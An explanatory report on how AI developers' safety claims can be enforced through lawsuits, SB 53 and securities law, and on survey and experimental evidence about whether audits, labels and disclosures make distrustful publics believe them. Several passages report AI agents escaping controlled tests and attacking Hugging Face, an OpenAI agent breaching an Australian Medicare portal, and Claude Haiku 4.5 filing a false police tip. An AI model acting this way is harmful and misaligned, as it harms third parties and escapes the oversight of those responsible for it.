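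OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It said that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It also wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The response doesn't address whether OpenAI's leaders knew of dangers while they were advertising ChatGPT's safety. The suits are at an early stage, and discovery could show whether they did.

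California's November suit concerns a more specific statement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Monitoring logs could show fairly clearly whether oversight was "constant".

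State attorneys general are mostly elected, and suing an unpopular technology company can win votes. Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring an outside law firm for a contingent fee, so the firm's pay would depend on the result. These incentives make the states less likely to go easy on OpenAI and more likely to exaggerate. Their complaints are best treated as accusations until the evidence is available.

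None of these suits is mainly about whether a developer trained a model toward an undisclosed goal. But published training goals can matter in court. Florida says OpenAI's nonprofit parent publishes the company's Model Spec, and cites this as one reason the court has authority over the parent. If customers sued over a model that secretly favored its maker, they could demand the developer's grading records. A judge would require some evidence before allowing this, and volunteers' tests of the model might provide it.

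### Statements to California and to investors

California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement is material if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgment. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

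In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The title page of California's November complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair-competition law lets the state act against businesses that break other laws, so prosecutors have more than one way to pursue a false safety claim.

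A company that sells shares to the public must file a document describing its business, governance and main risks. Investors who buy the shares can sue if the document contains an untrue statement of an important fact or a misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's filing to go public therefore exposes it to this kind of lawsuit over what it tells investors about its governance and its models' dangers, a risk that its blog posts had largely not carried.

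Courts give opinions more leeway than statements of fact. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a document for investors is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. However, it is false if the company doesn't hold the opinion, and it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is therefore partly a claim about the company's beliefs, and internal messages could contradict it. Anthropic's public Risk Report left out the company's doubt about how much AI was speeding up its research. A similar omission would be legally riskier in a document for investors.

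The risks a company lists for investors are limited evidence of what it believes, because warning about everything that might go wrong protects it from lawsuits. A developer can write that its models "could cause serious harm" whether or not it believes this. But it can face legal claims if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, which had warned of possible security problems without disclosing a flaw it had already found. A developer could face a similar claim if it warned only that its models might escape from tests when some already had.

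Securities law protects investors, not the public. If a developer lied about its model's political leanings and no investor cared, the lie might not count as material.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

A false statement is profitable if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. For example, if a false safety claim wins a developer $100 million in contracts and there is a 10% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter a company that cares only about money. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove more than 1,000 violations to exceed that amount. For a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

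Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus the profits from the alleged misconduct, according to PPC Land (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The maximum would be $1 million if the court counted 100 misleading advertisements, or $10 billion if it counted a million misled users. Even the larger sum is about 1.2% of the $850 billion at which Florida says investors have valued OpenAI.

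States acting together can obtain more. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children. Private suits can involve even larger sums. Musk's could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and he also wanted Altman and Brockman removed. Florida and Texas have both sued Altman personally, and a personal suit may concern an executive more than a fine on the company would.

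Courts can also order a company to change its behavior. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Such an order would make it risky for OpenAI to repeat the claim, but the company could comply by changing its advertisements without changing ChatGPT.

Delay weakens all these penalties. The jury heard Brockman's diary entries about nine years after he wrote them. Tom's Hardware reports in *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* that OpenAI is fighting to keep Florida's suit away from a state jury. Arguments over where to hear a case can take months before anyone examines the facts. AI models go out of date quickly, so a court may rule on a safety claim long after customers have stopped using the model the claim described.

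A settlement can also keep evidence from the public. Meta's settlement ended a trial before a jury decided the case. Companies often settle without admitting anything, and documents obtained in discovery can stay confidential. But states can negotiate for the release of documents as well as for money. Their 1998 settlement with the big US tobacco companies required the companies to put internal documents online, where researchers have studied them ever since. If the states settle with OpenAI, a similar condition would probably do more to help the public judge the company than a larger payment would.

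### Vague promises and enforceable ones

The easiest way to avoid liability is to say nothing definite. Courts generally treat broad boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which would be very hard to prove false. The 20% pledge is easier to challenge because it was more specific. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might conclude that OpenAI should not have given a number.

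Penalties for false statements can leave the public with fewer statements to check. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. But each developer writes its own, so it can promise less in the next version.

A developer's choice of words is evidence of whether it means what it says. If specific false claims are penalized and vague ones aren't, a developer that doesn't intend to keep a promise has more reason to word it vaguely. Suppose 60% of developers who intend to keep a promise would put it in enforceable words, compared with 20% of those who don't. A listener who initially sees a 20% chance that a developer intends to keep its promise should raise that to about 43% on seeing enforceable wording.

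A vague promise is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a change in wording, because honest companies also have cautious lawyers. Anyone can compare how a developer words the same claim in a blog post, its safety framework and its filings for investors, without needing the developer's cooperation or having to trust an auditor. If "we will not release a model until it passes these tests" becomes "we aim to test our models before release", someone has decided that the company shouldn't be bound by the original promise. The reason may be innocent, but reporters and investors can ask for it.

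## Public distrust and what has been shown to change it

A check that reliably exposes lies will reassure people only if they believe its result. Surveys give some idea of how much distrust an auditor has to overcome. Fewer experiments have tested how to overcome it, and the most useful ones concern elections, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

### How much distrust there is

More Americans dislike AI than like it, although the size of the gap depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent US surveys and found more negative views than positive in all of them. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is a partial exception.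 In its October 1–5 survey, 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that even heavy users of AI gave more negative answers about it than positive ones, by 34% to 23%. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

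Someone can dislike AI, perhaps because they fear for their job, and still believe everything its developers say. Survey questions about trust are therefore a closer measure of suspected bad faith than questions about whether people like AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. That question covers every business that uses AI, so it is weak evidence about trust in developers. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters doubt that the people running AI companies will put society first.

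Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has the most detailed questions on oversight. Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18–19, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should AI companies have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Should independent reviewers have to examine these systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
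| Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% support |
| Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| What are the industry's own proposals for regulation mainly designed to do? | Benefit the companies 43%, protect the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |

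The last question is probably the best available measure of suspected bad faith, because it is about motives. Nearly five times as many people chose the cynical answer as the charitable one. But the question was about proposals for regulation, and people might be more or less cynical about a company's training goals. Many respondents also had no firm view, and a check might persuade them much more easily than it would persuade committed doubters.

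The 89% support for independent review shows that people want it, but not that they would believe the reviewer. Verasight didn't ask whether they would, and few public surveys seem to have asked about trust in independent testers. In the persuasion model, a listener's estimate of the chance that the reviewer has been captured matters more than almost anything else, and nobody has measured that estimate among the public.

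Public trust in a government tester would differ widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. A state-appointed auditor might therefore satisfy most Singaporeans but not most Americans.

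In the United States, the answer also depends on party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a survey of February 17–23, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. This is probably because a Republican is now president. If so, a federal auditor could lose the trust of one party's supporters and gain the trust of the other's each time the presidency changes parties. A party's endorsement wouldn't help much either, since Navigator found that many Americans were unsure which party to trust on AI or trusted neither.

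### Pledges that changed and incidents that came out late

Doubters have some evidence, such as the pledge that Florida accuses OpenAI of breaking. In July 2023, the company promised to give its team working on the control of superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. The company could argue that the four years don't end until 2027, but that argument is less convincing because the team lasted less than a year.

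Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said the release was experimental and published the report a few weeks later. This was a minor lapse, although the report would have been most useful when people first started using the model.

Developers have also rewritten their safety frameworks. OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan,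 told the magazine that one company's promise to stop made little sense while its competitors kept going. The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports from Anthropic, which give outsiders some additional evidence.

The competitive argument may well be correct, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one continues. But both companies knew they had competitors when they made the original promises, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a developer will keep a pledge only until it puts the developer at a disadvantage, which is when people would most want it kept. In the companies' favor, they made these changes in public. That meets part of Brundage's standard for a trustworthy developer, under which others must be able to see a change of plan in time to act.

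Late disclosure does more damage, because it suggests there may be other undisclosed incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

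In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of this and other unintended actions by its models as minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A company may report an incident late because it hid the incident or because it didn't notice it, and outsiders can't tell which from the delay alone. Failing to notice is more innocent, but it still undermines the company's claim to monitor its models closely.

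This record includes only failures. Judging how reliable developers' pledges are would also require counting the ones they kept, which seldom make the news.

### Certification labels

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, tested whether a label on an AI system makes people trust it more. They asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate, from 0 to 100, their trust in AI systems described in short scenarios. The participants then read about a label that a system could earn by passing an independent audit, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label.

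Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones such as recommending music. These effects are small to medium, and they may be overstated because everyone gave both ratings within 15 minutes and could easily guess what the researchers expected. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs toward the survey but had no other part in the research.

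About 49% of participants said the government should award such a label, 37% said a nongovernmental organization should, and only 5% said a company should. Just over half thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. In separate interviews, some people doubted that a label would persuade anyone who was already critical.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, also found that labels raised trust, in three experiments. In the first, they compared separate groups, so participants couldn't simply adjust an earlier rating. But its 128 participants came from social media and direct messages, and their average age was 28. Labels that listed the principles behind them worked better than plain ones. Seeing a labeled system also made people trust unlabeled systems less, which would be unfair to an honest developer that nobody had yet audited.

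Other studies found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Participants were given an automated adviser with no quality assurance, one certified by a reliable agency, or one mathematically proven to take account of their preferences, while a control group was given a certified human adviser. The type of assurance had hardly any effect on trust. The median investment was about 30% higher with the mathematically proven adviser than in some of the other groups, but this difference was only descriptive. Learning whether the investment had succeeded changed people's trust much more.

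This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reassure the public with zero-knowledge proofs. The participants heard that a proof existed but couldn't check it, so they treated it as another statement from the bank.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, had already found that trust seals for AI generally made no difference, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted mathematical verification the most, even though they understood seals for it the least. The two studies share an author, so they are not entirely independent.

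Labels may also lose their effect once people use a product. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarizes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification initially raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but both effects faded with use. This is healthy when users can see the system's mistakes. However, someone who uses a chatbot every day learns whether it is helpful but might not notice a hidden training goal for years. Good experiences could increase their confidence in the developer's honesty without giving them any evidence of it.

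None of these studies deliberately recruited people who expected the developer to lie, so they say little about the hardest audience.

### Disclosing who paid for the check

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when told who paid an AI auditor. The nearest comparison comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The trials varied in quality, and each summary named the funder as either a drug company or the government's National Institutes of Health, or named no funder.

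Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial than when the government had (odds ratio 0.52). Company funding lowered their willingness as much for well-designed trials as for poor ones. If the public reacts similarly, disclosing that a developer paid its auditor would reduce confidence in careful audits as well as careless ones. To avoid this, someone else would have to pay the auditor.

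Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. An AI auditor who has disclosed a conflict of interest might feel freer to be lenient.

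### Election audits and voters who suspect fraud

The closest parallel to a public that suspects AI developers of bad faith is probably the American voters who believe fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. They suspect election officials, and an audit is supposed to reassure them. The parallel is imperfect because an election audit compares a count with paper ballots, so it has a right answer. Voters also take cues from party leaders, and AI companies have no equivalent following.

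Audits did not end distrust of the 2020 US election. The Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Nov 2021 Election Integrity Survey* (2021) found that many Republicans and Trump voters still believed a year later that fraud had been widespread, even though nearly every closely contested state had carried out an audit and more than 80 judges had heard challenges. About 75% thought officials had run the election well in their own community, compared with 61% in their state and only 32% nationally. *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, a thesis, also found that audit requirements did not predict voters' confidence well.

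Experiments suggest why. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans and told them about a presidential election that a Democrat had won. Hearing only that an audit had confirmed the result made no measurable difference to participants' confidence in it. Also hearing how far the audit's count differed from the original raised their confidence by about 0.06 on the study's scale that the right candidate had won, whether the difference was 0.02% or 1%. But it didn't significantly raise their confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended.

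Participants then repeatedly chose between two counties whose audits differed in several ways. They preferred counties that published the audit results, and this affected their choices more than any other difference. They also preferred audits that covered 10% of the ballots to audits that covered 1%. Within a realistic range, the number of errors the auditors found had no consistent effect.

Republicans and independents strongly preferred to have an outside contractor conduct the audit rather than election officials, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the partisan reviews that Republican politicians commissioned in Arizona and Wisconsin after 2020. The parties agreed on most other features of an audit, even though most Republicans thought officials miscounted more than 5% of ballots and most Democrats thought they miscounted under 1%.

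Explaining the safeguards can help more than announcing that a check took place. Just before the 2024 election, Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, showed 4,538 Americans either a car advertisement or a video of about a minute in which Stephen Richer, a Republican election official in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county protects its vote count. Richer's video raised trust in Maricopa's elections by about 0.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, with little difference between the parties. His explanation worked equally well as a television interview and as a studio recording made to look like a paid announcement.

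That increase is about 9% of the length of the scale, roughly what the Swiss label achieved for high-stakes uses. The researchers measured it immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether it lasted until the votes came in.

The video barely changed trust in elections elsewhere. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports the same pattern from an experiment that some of the same researchers ran with more than 6,000 Americans. Pictures summarizing an audit raised confidence only in the place that was audited. Explaining the audit process in simple steps raised confidence more than summarizing the results, and independents responded more than members of either party. By analogy, an audit of one AI developer might reassure people about that developer without changing their opinion of the rest of the industry.

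Corrections of false claims have a mixed record. Hearing unsupported claims of fraud lowers people's confidence in elections, and ordinary fact-checks afterwards haven't measurably restored it, overall or among Trump supporters. Corrections worked better in the United States and Brazil when they came from people speaking against their own side's interest, such as Republicans who said the 2020 election was fair.

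### Four possible explanations

When a check persuades people, it may be because anyone can repeat it. In the nearest test of this idea, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 Florida voters. They showed some an online dashboard with images of Leon County's ballots, which visitors could search and compare with the results. Others saw their own county's audit report. Case and colleagues concluded that viewing an audit can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive formats show promise.

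Together with the strong effect of publishing audit results, this suggests that people value being able to look for themselves. It doesn't show that they need to repeat the check, or that many would. The failure of the mathematically proven adviser also suggests this, because a proof that others could check did little for people who had no practical way to inspect it. Most of the public would be in the same position with a cryptographic proof about an AI model.

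There is more evidence that people believe a checker they already trust. The AI seals helped only among people who trusted the issuer, voters' views of contractors differed by party, and corrections worked when they came from an unexpected side. But Richer succeeded with all parties, which suggests that a checker can reach doubters without belonging to their camp. He knew the subject and explained it clearly, which may have mattered as much as his party.

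In 2021 Arizona's Republican-led senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a firm whose owner had promoted claims of fraud, to recount Maricopa County's ballots. The firm's count gave Biden a slightly larger lead than the official one. Two months later, 46% of Arizona's Republicans and Trump voters were confident in how their state ran elections, compared with 61% of such voters nationally. Their confidence might have been even lower without the recount. The firm's report also criticized the county's procedures, which gave doubters something else to cite. Still, the case gives little support to the idea that a favorable finding from the doubters' own inspector would settle a dispute about an AI developer.

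People may trust a checker more if it has published unfavorable findings. The persuasion model predicts this, because a captured checker has no reason to embarrass the company. In the dispute over METR, its supporters could point to its criticism of Anthropic's reports. The election studies tested the narrower question of how voters react to small errors. Voters tolerated them, and audits that found ten wrong ballots did slightly better than audits that found none. This suggests that an auditor can report minor faults without causing alarm. Nobody seems to have tested whether a history of criticizing a company makes an auditor's later praise more convincing, although the experiment would be cheap.

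The explanation with the least direct evidence is that people believe a company because it would face severe consequences if caught. Verasight's respondents wanted the government to be able to block risky systems, but this shows only that they want penalties, not that penalties would make them believe a company. Penalties may not build trust in the company itself. *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002), a laboratory study, found that when a binding contract made people cooperate, their partners credited the contract and did not come to trust them. Much of the cooperation stopped once the contract was removed.

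By analogy, a large fine for false safety claims might convince people that a developer will tell the truth while the law applies, without convincing them that it means well. This would be enough for most purposes, since a customer can rely on what a company says without admiring it. But it wouldn't reassure someone who worries about what the company will do once it becomes too powerful to fine.

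### Persuading people without detecting anything

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that restoring trust is the wrong aim. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), she explains that trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it, and that refusing to trust the untrustworthy is just as valuable. To do either, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, so they need evidence they can assess.

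By this standard, a check that persuades people without detecting anything fails, and it does more harm the more people it persuades. Suppose honest and dishonest developers have equal numbers of customers, and hearing that a developer passed persuades one customer in ten to trust it. If every developer can buy a pass, the check misleads one customer for each one it rightly reassures. If 95% of honest developers and 28% of dishonest ones pass, it rightly reassures about 3.4 customers for each one it misleads. Better publicity would increase both groups by the same proportion, so only better detection improves the ratio.

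Most of the experiments on labels measured only how much a label persuades people. The AI systems in the Swiss study were hypothetical, so no auditor had examined them, and the extra nine points of trust came entirely from reading about a label. A dishonest developer might get much of the same benefit from a well-designed label without an audit.

Developers could also win trust through good communication. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* describes an experiment in which people read short descriptions of invented companies. They favored companies that explained their technology clearly and acted on public feedback, while data quality and the technology's performance mattered less. Clear explanations and public consultation are good habits, but a dishonest company could adopt both while training its model toward something other than its stated goals.

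The opposite failure is a reliable check that nobody believes. An honest developer that pays for one gains little, and people may avoid a product that would have helped them. O'Neill's argument applies here too, because distrusting a trustworthy developer is also a mistake.

Researchers could test for both failures at once by showing participants two developers, one of which is lying, along with the results of a check. A good check would raise trust in the honest developer and lower it in the liar. The experiment should include people who already expect both developers to lie, and measure their trust again several months later.
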